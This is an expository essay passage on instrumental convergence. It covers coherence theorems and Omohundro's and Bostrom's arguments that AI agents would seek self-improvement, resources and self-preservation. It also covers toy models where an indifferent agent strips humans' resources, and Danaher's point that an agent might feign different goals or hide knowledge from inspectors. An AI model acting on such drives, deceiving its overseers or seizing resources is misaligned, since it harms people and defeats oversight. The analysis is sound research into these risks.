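The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences among gambles with known odds. In its usual modern form, it rests on four assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
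|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | Having no view on how chess wins compare with checkers wins |
| Transitivity | An agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C | The circular preference among A, B and C |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse | Refusing any chance of C, however small, when B is available |
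| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of some other outcome does not change which is better | Preferring tea to coffee, but a coin flip between coffee and cake to one between tea and cake |

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Suppose a chess program assigns a utility of 0 to a loss and 1 to a win, and is indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble with a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. A draw then has a utility of 0.4. The program must prefer an even chance of winning or losing to a draw, because that gamble has an expected utility of 0.5. It must be indifferent between a draw and a gamble with a 20% chance of a win, a 50% chance of a draw and a 30% chance of a loss, which has an expected utility of 0.4.

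The theorem applies even to an agent that never calculates an expected utility, if its preferences satisfy the theorem's assumptions. It does not limit what the agent may value. It also does not imply that an agent that violates one of the assumptions will want to change, so Omohundro needed a separate argument for that.

### Repairing faults before anyone exploits them

Omohundro began by contrasting self-improvement with evolution and markets, two older processes that make agents more rational. If birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, the ones that ignored their reflections would have left more offspring. In a market, traders look for other people's inconsistencies and profit from them. But he pointed out that evolution and markets act only on faults that something is already exploiting. A bird can carry a harmful preference for thousands of generations if nothing in its surroundings triggers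 it.

A self-improving AI could inspect its own structure for every fault, including those that no competitor has found yet. Omohundro expected it to have an incentive to remove them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

An agent that corrected only the faults worth correcting might never become fully consistent. Suppose the agent with circular preferences has a 1% chance each year of meeting a trader who would take 30 coins from it. Its expected loss is 0.3 coins a year. If finding and repairing the fault costs 6 coins, the repair is worthwhile only if the agent expects to operate for more than 20 years. As with the chess program's search algorithm, whether the change is worthwhile depends on how long the benefit lasts.

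### When consistency is not worth its price

Bostrom accepted that an agent whose probabilities break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, but he thought this was a weak reason to correct every inconsistency. An agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by being inconsistent. It may even gain from leaving its beliefs alone, because checking them takes effort.

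One reply is that nobody can refuse every bet. Omohundro mentioned a driver who must guess which of two freeways is clearer, and such a choice is effectively a bet. But the driver mainly needs accurate estimates of the traffic. A driver who gives a jammed road a 90% chance of being clear and a 10% chance of being jammed has consistent beliefs but will still be late.

There may also be risks in becoming fully rational. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, observed that an expected-utility maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function omits for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent that does not yet understand its own values well might therefore think it too dangerous to adopt a utility function, since it could permanently leave out something it values. Armstrong and his co-authors also noted that people buy pointless extended warranties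 but rarely fall for the same trick indefinitely. An AI that was not yet an expected-utility maximiser and could keep its losses similarly small would be under little pressure to eliminate them, even though a maximiser would find any avoidable loss unacceptable.

The philosopher Adam Bales developed the point about trade-offs further in 2023, noting that successful organisations tolerate circular preferences. Suppose that on a three-member board, Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can have consistent preferences, but the board will vote for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Companies face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, so either circular preferences do them little harm or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

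Bales also argued that consistency offers less protection than it appears to. Someone can exploit an AI with perfectly consistent preferences by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more about the stock market. Repairing a preference can also look like a loss to the agent making the repair. Suppose the agent in the money pump breaks its circle by reversing its preference for C over A. Its new self would pay a coin to exchange C for A. The present agent still prefers C, so it would see that trade as paying to make things worse.

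The pressure that Omohundro described remains despite these objections. Bales concluded that AI systems may well come closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that they often meet and in which others are likely to exploit them. This conclusion is much weaker than Omohundro's prediction that every system will converge on the same kind of agent, but it fits his condition about expense better.

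### Avoiding sure losses without maximising expected utility

Even an agent determined to avoid every sure loss might not have to maximise expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that it could have incomplete preferences. Suppose it has no preference between A and B, or between B and a slightly worse version of A. This differs from indifference, because an agent indifferent between A and B would prefer B to the worse version of A.

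Such an agent appears to be open to a money pump. It could swap A for B, since it doesn't prefer A, and then swap B for A−, since it doesn't prefer B, ending up with something definitely worse than it had at the start. Thornley proposes that the agent follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, it would then refuse A−, avoiding the sure loss without having to decide how A and B compare.

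John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in 2023 that such agents still have a reason to fill the gaps in their preferences. For example, suppose a program cares about speed and accuracy but has no exchange rate between them, so it rejects any change that makes either one worse. It expects to receive one of two equally likely offers. The first would gain it 5 points of accuracy for 1 point of speed, and the second would gain it 5 points of speed for 1 point of accuracy. It will refuse both if it judges them separately. If it commits in advance to accepting either one, it will gain an average of 2 points on each measure. A program that can edit itself can make that commitment, and afterwards it will behave as though it had an exchange rate.

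This reply shows that incomplete preferences can make an agent miss a benefit, even when they never cause it a sure loss. The strength of this reply depends on whether the agent foresees such offers and can commit to a policy. Thornley later proposed deliberately giving AI systems incomplete preferences, so that they would have no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown. This design stays safe only if the system does not find it worthwhile to fill that gap in its preferences.

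The continuity assumption raises a similar difficulty. Bales pointed out that no known money pump exploits every agent that violates it. For example, an agent might pay one coin to avoid a disaster whether its chance is 10%, 0.1% or one in a billion. The agent gets something it wants for each coin, even if the spending may seem strange. Economists can model agents that violate continuity, or even both continuity and completeness, but these models restrict behaviour less and so predict less.

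### Whether "maximises expected utility" predicts anything

Rohin Shah (2018) argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that even if all these difficulties were solved and powerful AI systems did become consistent, people would still know very little about how the systems would behave. A robot that only twitches on the floor perfectly maximises expected utility if its utility function gives the value 1 to its exact sequence of twitches and 0 to everything else. Such a function can be written for any behaviour, so knowing that an agent maximises some utility function does not rule out any behaviour.

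The same reinterpretation works on money pumps. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, described a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not exploited her if she wanted to visit Paris and come back. Likewise, someone watching the agent pay 3 coins to end up with C again could say that it enjoys trading.

Grace accepted the logic of Shah's argument but gave two reasons why it does not settle what AI systems will do. First, a theorem can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. Second, an agent's internal preferences and beliefs can conflict even when an observer can invent a consistent explanation for what it does. She compared two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car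 is moving, but the second probably will once the couple agree.

Her more detailed example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. The program may like agreeing to offers. But if it wants a good membership and a low price, and weighed quality and price differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

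Grace expected the change to make such a program pursue its goals more effectively. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at 10 blue balls and sometimes at 15 will probably settle on a figure in between, such as 12. It is unlikely to develop an unrelated wish, such as to ride a dolphin. With a steady exchange rate, it would stop undoing its own work and become more goal-directed, more consistently doing whatever made the outcomes it favoured more likely.

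She also admitted that nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Humans have not become consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Together these choices violate independence. But human history is only weak evidence about AI, because computers may be much easier to modify than people.

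The dispute was still going on in 2026. One commenter on Shah's post argued that training would eliminate circular preferences in practice, because a system rewarded for later outcomes scores badly whenever it cycles through the same options. The commenter argued that very incoherent systems could not have carried out the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. Another commenter replied that this argument assumes the system cares about outcomes. The theorem doesn't establish that assumption, though training can make it true. Shah himself has written that progress in reinforcement learning (training by reward) made him expect powerful AI systems to be more goal-directed than he once thought. The attack is better evidence of persistence than of full rationality, since agents can cooperate on a long task even if their preferences violate independence or completeness.

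### What survives if the claim fails

The argument that an agent would improve its own mind depends very little on the agent becoming fully rational. The agent needs to compare its prospects with and without a better algorithm and act on the comparison, but it doesn't need a consistent ranking of every possible gamble.

Suppose the chess program prefers more wins and more elegant games, but has no exchange rate between the two. A new search algorithm would raise its expected wins from 500 to 588 and its expected number of elegant games from 100 to 110. The program has a reason to write the algorithm, even though its preferences are incomplete, because both numbers go up. If the algorithm instead raised expected wins but cut the expected number of elegant games to 80, the program would have no preference either way. Incomplete preferences therefore reduce the number of improvements an agent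 has reason to seek, but some remain.

An agent that accepts the first plan it considers good enough would also want some improvements. If its standard were 550 expected wins, it would reject its present code, adopt the new algorithm and then stop looking. The usefulness claim holds for this agent only until it meets its standard, because it then has no reason to keep improving.

If an agent does not maximize expected utility, Good's theorem no longer guarantees that free information will do it no harm. Better cognition is still usually useful to such an agent, with exceptions that depend on how it chooses.

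Agents with circular preferences are the hardest case, because extra ability may only help them waste resources faster. A better engine would take Omohundro's driver around the Bay Area more quickly without making the trip more worthwhile. Better prediction can still help such an agent, even if its preferences stay the same. The agent that foresaw all three trades stopped after the first and kept 29 of its 30 coins.

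## The qualified versions of 2012, by Bostrom and by Omohundro

Bostrom's 2012 version of the claim requires only that an agent be intelligent, not that it be fully rational. By intelligent he meant roughly that it is good at predicting, planning and finding means to its ends. He also listed circumstances in which such an agent would have no use for a better mind. Omohundro published a new version of his argument the same year, which allowed for agents that have little computing power. These revisions make the claim weaker than it was in 2008, and easier to defend.

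### The instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom was trying to solve a prediction problem raised by his *orthogonality thesis*, which held that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to work out the digits of pi for ever. People who knew only that a machine was intelligent would know almost nothing about what it ultimately wanted.

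He saw three ways to predict its behaviour anyway. If its designers were competent, it would pursue the goal they chose. If they had made it by copying a human brain, it might keep that person's motives. Without either kind of knowledge, people could still ask which instrumental goals would help with most of the final goals that the machine might have. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is his answer to that question. In steps, it runs as follows:

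1. There are several things that would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal.
2. This is true for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations.
3. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things.

The first two steps make up the usefulness claim, and the third is the pursuit claim. Bostrom gave five examples: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

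Step 2 contains two separate tests, whether something is useful for many goals and whether it is useful in many situations. A map of the London Underground serves almost any goal but only in London, while a book of chess openings works anywhere but only for winning at chess. Better reasoning does well on both tests, so it is one of the more plausible items on the list.

Bostrom did not say how wide a "wide range" is, or how to count possible goals. Just before he stated the thesis, he wrote that "almost any intelligent agent" would be likely to pursue these instrumental goals, but the thesis itself covers only many agents. The difference matters for predicting what a particular machine will do. An engineer could safely assume that the next capable agent would seek a better mind if 99% of such agents did, but would need to know a lot more about it if 60% did.

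Bostrom got from step 2 to step 3 by arguing that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise what would help it. He therefore concentrated on a hypothetical superintelligence that reasons far better than any human. But an agent that recognises a reason still has to weigh it against others. The chess program with only 50 games left can recognise that a better search algorithm would help it, and still be right not to write one. A more intelligent program would be better at finding improvements, but also at judging which ones aren't worth making.

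### The argument for cognitive enhancement

Bostrom argued that improvements in rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions, making it more likely to achieve its final goals. He therefore expected many types of intelligent agent to adopt cognitive enhancement as an instrumental goal. He added that agents will value many kinds of information for similar reasons, and cited the standard result that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility.

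The first sentence is hard to deny, because Bostrom had already defined intelligence as skill at working out how to achieve goals. The argument does not use Omohundro's central point from 2008, that the benefits of an improvement last, so it does not show how much an agent would give up for a better mind. Bostrom addressed that question in a list of exceptions longer than the argument itself.

### When an agent would not want a better mind

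The simplest exception is for abilities that do not help an agent achieve its goals. Bostrom saw no general reason for an agent to seek such forms of rationality, intelligence or knowledge, since it need not value understanding for its own sake. His example was perfect consistency among an agent's probabilities. A chess program would likewise have no reason to learn French history.

An agent with access to reliable expert advice may also have little need of its own intelligence. Suppose the chess program can consult a stronger engine before every move without giving up any games, and that this already raises its share of wins to 60%. The new search algorithm would have raised it to the same 60%, so writing it would now use up 20 games for no gain. But if access to the engine were due to end after 100 games, the program would again have a reason to write the algorithm, because it would play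 the other 900 games alone. An agent that relies on advice also needs enough intelligence to tell a good adviser from a bad one.

Intelligence and knowledge have drawbacks too, including the time and effort of acquiring them and the storage and processing they need afterwards, so an agent might prefer to have less of both. Suppose a library of endgames wins the chess program 3 extra games out of 1,000, but takes up so much memory that the program searches more slowly and loses 10 games it would have won. The program does better if it deletes the library, even though it then has less knowledge of chess.

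Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, since it needs to process less information once it has stopped moving. The example shows that the most useful amount of brain can fall when life gets simpler. But because natural selection produced this behavior and the larva does not choose it, the example is weaker evidence about what an intelligent agent would choose. An AI that was unsure of its future tasks would have more reason than a sea squirt to keep abilities it was not using.

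Some agents have final goals that involve not knowing things. A football fan who has recorded a match will avoid hearing the score, even though the information is accurate and easy to get. Designers could give a machine a goal of this kind, such as marking essays without knowing who wrote them.

The remaining exceptions involve other agents. A guard who does not know the combination of a safe cannot open it for a robber, and a robber who knows this has no reason to threaten him. People may also prefer an assistant that has not read their letters, and the assistant may do better by respecting that preference. Bostrom grouped such cases under strategic commitments, signalling and social preferences.

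Suppose someone offers the chess program a free record of its opponents' past games, which would raise its share of wins from 50% to 52%, or 20 extra wins over 1,000 games. But the organisers of a separate tournament of 100 games inspect each program's memory and admit only those without such a record. The program can expect 520 wins from 1,000 games with the record, or 550 wins from 1,100 games without it, so it should turn the record down. Bostrom observed in a footnote that the usual models of the value of information assume that nobody can see into the agent and that the agent does not care about knowledge for its own sake. The first assumption fails in the tournament, and the second fails for the football fan.

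All of these reasons affect people, and Bostrom thought that making commitments, sending signals and satisfying other people's preferences often matter more to us than being cleverer. Human behaviour is therefore a poor guide to a machine in very different circumstances. An AI far more capable than everyone around it would have no better adviser. If nobody could threaten it or refuse it anything, it would also have little reason to stay ignorant because of how others might respond. It would still have no use for knowledge that changed none of its decisions, and its computation would still use resources.

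### The case in which demand would be very high

Bostrom thought that a rational agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly "at least" in the special case where its final goals are fairly unbounded, so that it can always achieve more of what it wants, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Being first might give it a decisive advantage, which would let it shape the future of life from Earth, and use whatever resources it could reach in space, according to its own preferences.

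An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might expect to manage a trillion on its present hardware, but a million times as many if it became the first superintelligence. An improvement that raised its chance of this from 1% to 2% would add about 10,000 trillion digits to its expected total, which is 10,000 times what its present hardware could produce. It would sacrifice a great deal for that improvement. By contrast, if an AI wants only the first billion digits and is already 99% certain to get them, no improvement could raise its chance of success by more than one percentage point.

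A limited goal does not guarantee limited demand for resources, however. In his discussion of resources, Bostrom imagined an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to count them repeatedly, because each check makes it very slightly more certain of success. It would keep checking forever if it had nothing better to do and the checks had no downside that mattered to it. A better mind might help with the checking too. But this depends on improvement having almost no downside, and even a small one would make the agent stop at some point.

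The other condition depends on the world as well as on the agent. In his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a single project would probably gain a decisive advantage if the step from roughly human ability to superintelligence were fast or only moderately slow. If many AI systems of similar ability developed side by side over decades, none could expect such an advantage. They would have a reason to keep up with each other, but they would also depend on each other's trust and could buy each other's advice, so the social exceptions would matter again. People who doubt that one system could get far ahead of all the others can therefore accept Bostrom's general argument and still reject the very high demand.

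### Faster algorithms, and the word "drive"

Bostrom put faster algorithms under "technological perfection", although they look like an obvious case of cognitive enhancement. He defined better technology, at its simplest, as a more efficient way of turning a given set of inputs into outputs that the agent values. An algorithm that lets a program do the same thinking in less time on the same hardware fits that definition. Extra hardware comes under resource acquisition. Bostrom therefore split what Omohundro had treated in 2008 as a single drive to self-improve across three headings.

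The headings overlap. A chess program with a time limit will find better moves if its search runs faster, so a more efficient algorithm also improves its decisions. In the book, Bostrom listed discovering the basic laws of physics under cognitive enhancement but noted that it could also go under technology.

The classification does bring in further qualifications. Bostrom pointed out that a new technology takes effort as well as money, since its users have to learn it and fit it together with everything else they have. Whether it is an improvement also depends on whose goals it is judged by. The Luddite handloom weavers may have had good reasons to oppose mechanised looms, which made the textile industry more efficient and their skills obsolete. Good's selfish machine, which did not want to design its successor, was in much the same position.

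Bostrom listed several reasons why even an AI with no rivals might decide against developing a new technology. It might have no use for the technology, or care too little about the distant future to find the development worthwhile. One of its final goals might rule the technology out, or it might have committed itself earlier not to develop it. It might also worry that the technology would threaten its own stability, a concern that applies directly to an agent considering rewriting its own mind.

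Bostrom also rejected Omohundro's word "drive", although he found it short and evocative. He objected that it suggests an instrumental goal pulls at a machine the way hunger pulls at a person, who may resist by willpower. He also noted that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though doing so is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies. Filling them in keeps people out of trouble that would interfere with most of their other plans.

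People would stop filling in tax returns as soon as the government stopped asking for them, whereas hunger returns whether or not eating serves any further purpose. If cognitive enhancement is like a tax return, an agent will pursue it as long as it helps and then stop. Omohundro's own language sometimes encouraged the comparison with hunger. In his 2012 chapter, he imagined a chess robot whose designers stop it from robbing people at cash machines by making it assign a low utility to being near one, and he wrote that the robot would feel "a kind of 'revulsion'" if it came too close.

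### What Bostrom changed in 2014

*Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much larger audience. Chapter 7 repeats most of the 2012 paper with small changes of wording. The thesis now covers "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents" instead of "many intelligent agents", and the word "situated" reflects the fact that what is useful to an agent depends on its situation. The chapter keeps all the exceptions for cognitive enhancement, as well as the special case.

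Bostrom added the caveat that there might be important instrumental reasons that people have not thought of, and that an agent would discover only at a very high level of intelligence. An agent's behaviour could then become harder to predict as it became more capable, whereas the 2012 paper had presented greater intelligence mainly as making agents easier to predict. We cannot rule out that one of those reasons would count against further self-improvement.

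The larger change was in how Bostrom used the thesis. In the next chapter, he considers whether the default outcome of building a superintelligence is doom. His argument combines instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis and the advantage of being first, and it relies mostly on the convergent goals of acquiring resources and removing threats. Cognitive enhancement matters at an earlier stage, because it would help a system gain its lead.

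### Omohundro on agents with limited computation

Omohundro's 2012 chapter, "Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good", starts from the same kind of chess robot as before. This time, however, he worked out what it would cost to be perfectly rational. Suppose an agent will act N times, can have any of s sensations at each step and can choose among a actions. To find the best action by straightforward calculation, it must consider every possible sequence of sensations and actions, which takes a number of computational steps that grows in proportion to

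N · sᴺ · aᴺ

With 10 steps, 10 sensations and 10 actions, this comes to 10²¹. A computer that performed a billion operations a second would need about 32,000 years to choose its first move. If the agent had to plan for one more step, the calculation would take 110 times as long.

Real systems therefore have to fall short of full rationality, and Omohundro wanted to describe the ones that fall short in a sensible way. He called them *rationally shaped* systems. A "shaper" picks the best design from a class C of designs that fit within some limit on computation. Each design has an internal state xₜ. A rule T says how each new sensation Sₜ changes that state, and a rule A says which action to take in each state. The shaper chooses the pair of rules in C that gives the highest value of

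Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) · P(S₁, …, S_N | A(x₁), …, A(x_N))

where the sum runs over all possible sequences of sensations. This is expected utility again, but the shaper does the calculation and the system only follows its rules. Omohundro's examples of shapers include evolution, parents, AI researchers, and AI systems that design their own later versions.

As the limit on computation rises, the best design changes. For the early stages, Omohundro described simple environments in which each design does as well as a perfectly rational one.

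| Design | What the system does | Where this is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Constant action | Always does the same thing | A line with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right |
| Stimulus and response | Reacts directly to what it senses now | A grid with a reward in the middle, if it can sense which side of the middle it is on |
| Simple learning | Finds out a few facts that its shaper did not know | Two levers with unknown payoffs, where it tries both and then keeps to the better one |
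| Deliberation | Builds a model of its surroundings and plans with it | One of several complex worlds, when it has too little memory to store a ready response for every world |

A system with still more computing power and a long enough life would find it worthwhile to model and improve parts of its own reasoning, much as Russell and Wefald's agent did. The most refined version is a self-improving system, which can model all of its behaviour and completely redesign itself. Only a system with enough computing power to do the full calculation would go beyond this and be perfectly rational.

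Self-improvement comes near the end of this sequence, an important change from 2008. An agent that lives on the line and always moves left would gain nothing from a better mind. In the 2012 version, whether a system has reason to improve itself depends on how complicated its environment is, how long it will last and how much computation it can use.

Omohundro nevertheless wrote that the basic drives apply to limited systems "almost as strongly" as to fully rational ones. His evidence was that even simple insects, whose actions are entirely pre-programmed, protect themselves and avoid predators. This supports his claim for self-protection but not for self-improvement, because no insect redesigns its own nervous system. Evolution has made all the improvements to insects, and by Omohundro's own account an agent begins to improve itself only when it has plenty of computing power.

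He also excluded systems he called "perverse", such as those that want to destroy themselves, use up their resources or be wrong about the world, because he considered them irrelevant to practical technology. This is reasonable if designers get the goals they intend, but less so if training can produce goals that nobody chose. His chapter assumes little about the agent, but it idealises the shaper as fully rational, which no engineer or evolutionary process is.

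### How much intelligence is worth buying

Omohundro then considered a graph of the best available design's expected utility against its computing resources. The curve never falls, because a system can leave extra resources unused, and it levels off once the system can do the full calculation. In between, it is usually concave, so each extra unit of computing adds less than the one before. The first units let a system grasp the main features of its environment, and later ones add finer detail. A shaper that has to give something up for computing should therefore keep adding it until the gain from a little more equals the loss. Omohundro used this to explain why insects still exist alongside mammals, since a small brain is the better use of resources in a simple enough niche.

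Suppose the nth unit of computing adds 100/2ⁿ to an agent's expected utility, and every unit costs 5.

| Unit | Gain at ordinary stakes | Gain at stakes 100 times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 | 5,000 |
| 4th | 6.25 | 625 |
| 5th | 3.13 | 312.5 |
| 10th | 0.10 | 9.77 |
| 11th | 0.05 | 4.88 |

At ordinary stakes, the agent buys 4 units, because the fifth would add only 3.13 and cost 5. At stakes 100 times as high, it buys 10, because the tenth still adds more than 5 and the eleventh does not. Even at ordinary stakes, the fifth unit and every one after it would be useful, so the claim that improvement is useful to the agent holds without limit, but the claim that the agent will pursue it holds only for the first 4 units.

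The example also gives numbers for the sea squirt's case. Suppose the agent already has 6 units, and keeping each one running subtracts 5 from its gains. The last two units together add about 4.7 and subtract 10, so the agent does better to give them up.

In this example, the agent buys only one more unit each time the stakes double, because returns diminish quickly. If the nth unit added 100/n² instead, the agent would still buy 4 units at ordinary stakes, but it would buy 44 at stakes 100 times as high. Predicting how far a machine would go in improving itself therefore requires knowing how quickly its returns diminish, which neither Bostrom nor Omohundro estimated.

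Bostrom's special case may not fit a concave curve. Suppose the gains halve with each unit as before, but an agent that reaches 8 units also becomes the first superintelligence and gains a further 10,000. An agent that considered one unit at a time would stop at 4 and miss this gain, while one that looked further ahead would spend 20 on the next 4 units to get it. Weighing what it must spend against what it would gain can therefore lead an agent to seek a little more intelligence or a great deal more, depending on whether a large reward lies just beyond its present ability.

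Omohundro used the idea of limited resources again in later versions. In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), he argued that military and economic pressures would lead designers to build approximately rational systems. This supports a premise he had mostly assumed in 2008. In *Positive Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides from 2014, he gave the main pressures as competition and the need for quick decisions, as in missile defence and financial trading. The 2013 article appeared in a journal in 2014. In *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* (2014), Omohundro reported that it had become the journal's most downloaded paper and that most of the press coverage focused on the dangers of uncontrolled AI.

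These versions also changed the point at which self-improvement ends. In 2008, it ended when the system became the economist's perfectly rational agent. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro wrote that a sufficiently powerful system should come close to the best behaviour possible "for its level of resources", and that it would become more rational as it acquired more resources. The stopping point can therefore move. If the price of computing in the example fell from 5 to 3, the agent would buy a fifth unit. A system that can make computing cheaper for itself, or obtain more of it, might not stay at any one level for long.

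### The versions compared

The versions differ most in how many agents they cover. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, summarised Omohundro's original claim as applying to sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". Neither of the 2012 versions needs to be that broad.

| | The 2008 argument | The convergence thesis, 2012 | The chapter on limited agents, 2012 |
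|---|---|---|---|
| Main premise | An improvement costs something once and benefits the agent for its whole future | Better reasoning improves decisions, whatever the agent's goal | More computing raises expected utility, usually by less with each unit |
| Agents covered | Sufficiently powerful goal-seeking systems of any design | Many intelligent agents, especially superintelligent ones | Systems that are as rational as their resources allow |
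| Where improvement stops | Close to full rationality, if repairs are not too expensive | Where more ability would no longer help, or would cost too much | Where the next unit of computing costs more than it adds |
| Exceptions | Goals that explicitly counteract the drive | Useless ability, expert advice, costs, goals that involve ignorance, strategic and social reasons | "Perverse" goals, simple environments, and goals that counteract the drive |

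The legal philosopher John Danaher wrote one of the first careful summaries of Bostrom's thesis, which the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, published in July 2014. He compared convergent goals to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks" in evolution. Eyesight, for example, is useful in so many environments that unrelated groups of animals have repeatedly evolved it. Danaher noted that Bostrom's idea is broader than Dennett's, because evolution has a single overall goal, while Bostrom's agents could have almost any goal. The comparison also allows for exceptions, since some fish that live in dark caves have lost their eyes.

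Danaher offered little criticism, partly because "Bostrom qualifies his own examples quite a bit anyway". He repeated the exceptions for useless skills and outside help, and added that people build AI partly to hand over some of their own thinking. But in places his summary stated the thesis more strongly than Bostrom had. He applied its basic rule to "all agents", where Bostrom had written "many". He also said that the first AI able to become superintelligent might value its own enhancement very highly, but left out Bostrom's condition that its goals be fairly unbounded. An AI that wanted only the first billion digits of pi could fit Danaher's description, yet it would gain almost nothing from enhancing itself.

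Danaher mainly doubted Bostrom's suggestion that an agent might change its final goals to win the trust of others. He thought the agent would more likely keep its real goals and pretend to have different ones. The same doubt applies to an agent that stays ignorant for strategic reasons, because it might do better to learn the facts and pretend that it had not. Bostrom's examples assume that others can inspect the agent's mind. The chess program has a reason to refuse the record of its opponents' games only because the organisers inspect its memory. If it could hide a copy from them, it could expect 572 wins instead of 550.

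## Mathematical toy models of useful resources, 2015 to 2022

Bostrom and Omohundro argued mostly from examples and informal reasoning that some instrumental goals serve almost any final goal. From 2015, a few researchers tried to prove this for simplified agents in simplified worlds. Their theorems support the claim that an AI would acquire resources and keep its options open much better than the claim that it would improve its own mind, because most of the agents in these models already always make the best possible choice.

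### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to test a common reply to Omohundro, that a powerful AI with no interest in people would leave them alone. Their model divides the universe into n regions. Each region i has a state sᵢ, and at each step the agent picks an action for every region. The agent also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent sends there, and those actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Technology counts as a resource along with energy and matter, because a new machine makes new actions possible.

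The agent cares about the state of each region when it stops acting. Its total utility is

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

and it follows whichever feasible strategy makes this total highest. If Uᵢ is the same for every state of region i, the agent is indifferent to that region. An agent that cares only about region 1, for example, might be indifferent to region 2, where people live. It would then act in region 2 only to get something it could use in region 1.

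The main theorem concerns an agent that is indifferent to region i. Suppose the agent can extract resources from region i with a plan that returns at least as many resources as it uses, as solar panels eventually generate the energy that went into making them. Suppose also that these resources would let it get more utility from the other regions than it could get without taking any resources from region i. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from region i.

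In the proof, let w be the fixed value the agent puts on region i. The agent can get v + w if it takes the resources, but at most u + w, which is less, if it doesn't. So no strategy that leaves the resources alone can be optimal.

The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about region i. If the agent's utility differs by Δ between the region's best and worst states, it will still take the resources whenever v is greater than u + Δ. A mild preference for leaving people alone is therefore outweighed once the resources are valuable enough, just as the chess program's preference for its original code was outweighed once it had enough games left. If the resources are free but would not help the agent, taking them is still one of its optimal strategies, so an observer can't rule it out.

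### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares analyzed a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, though 1s may count for more in some regions.

Suppose that people live in a region of three bits that the agent cares nothing about, and that a second region contains five 0s, each worth 1 to the agent if it becomes a 1. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn one 0 for every 0 it changes, so it ends up with two 1s. If it burns all three of the people's bits, it can change three 0s, then burn one of the remaining two to change the other, ending up with four 1s. So u is 2 and v is 4, and the agent would leave the people's region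 intact only if doing so were worth at least the difference, 2, to it.

The people are no safer if the agent does care about the 1s in their region, because it will change their bits to 1s or burn them for energy, leaving at most one 0. The people probably wanted neither outcome. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also used their model to answer writers who had suggested that powerful AI systems would prefer to trade with people. The agent in the model trades only while trade gains it more than force would, which is close to Shulman's condition for cooperation.

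### What the result depends on

The theorem assumes that extracting the resources yields more than it uses up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued for this empirical assumption with figures for energy. Sunlight brings roughly 10⁷ joules a day to each square metre of land, and living matter holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy per square metre. They added that richer supplies elsewhere in space would not protect the Earth, since an agent could use both.

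Other assumptions also make resources seem more useful than they sometimes are. In the model, extra resources never do harm, because the agent can leave them unused. This excludes cases like the tournament that barred any chess program with a record of its opponents' games. The time spent collecting resources also doesn't matter unless there is a deadline, because only the final state counts. The chess program, however, lost games while it rewrote its code.

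The model also assumes that the agent always finds the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that this makes the agent more or less omniscient. They argued that if a perfect agent would strip a region of its resources, a very capable but imperfect one probably would too, provided it could work out how. The model doesn't show how capable an imperfect agent would have to be.

### Power as an average over goals

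The theorem about regions concerns an agent with one particular utility function. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues asked instead which actions would be best for most of the goals an agent might have.

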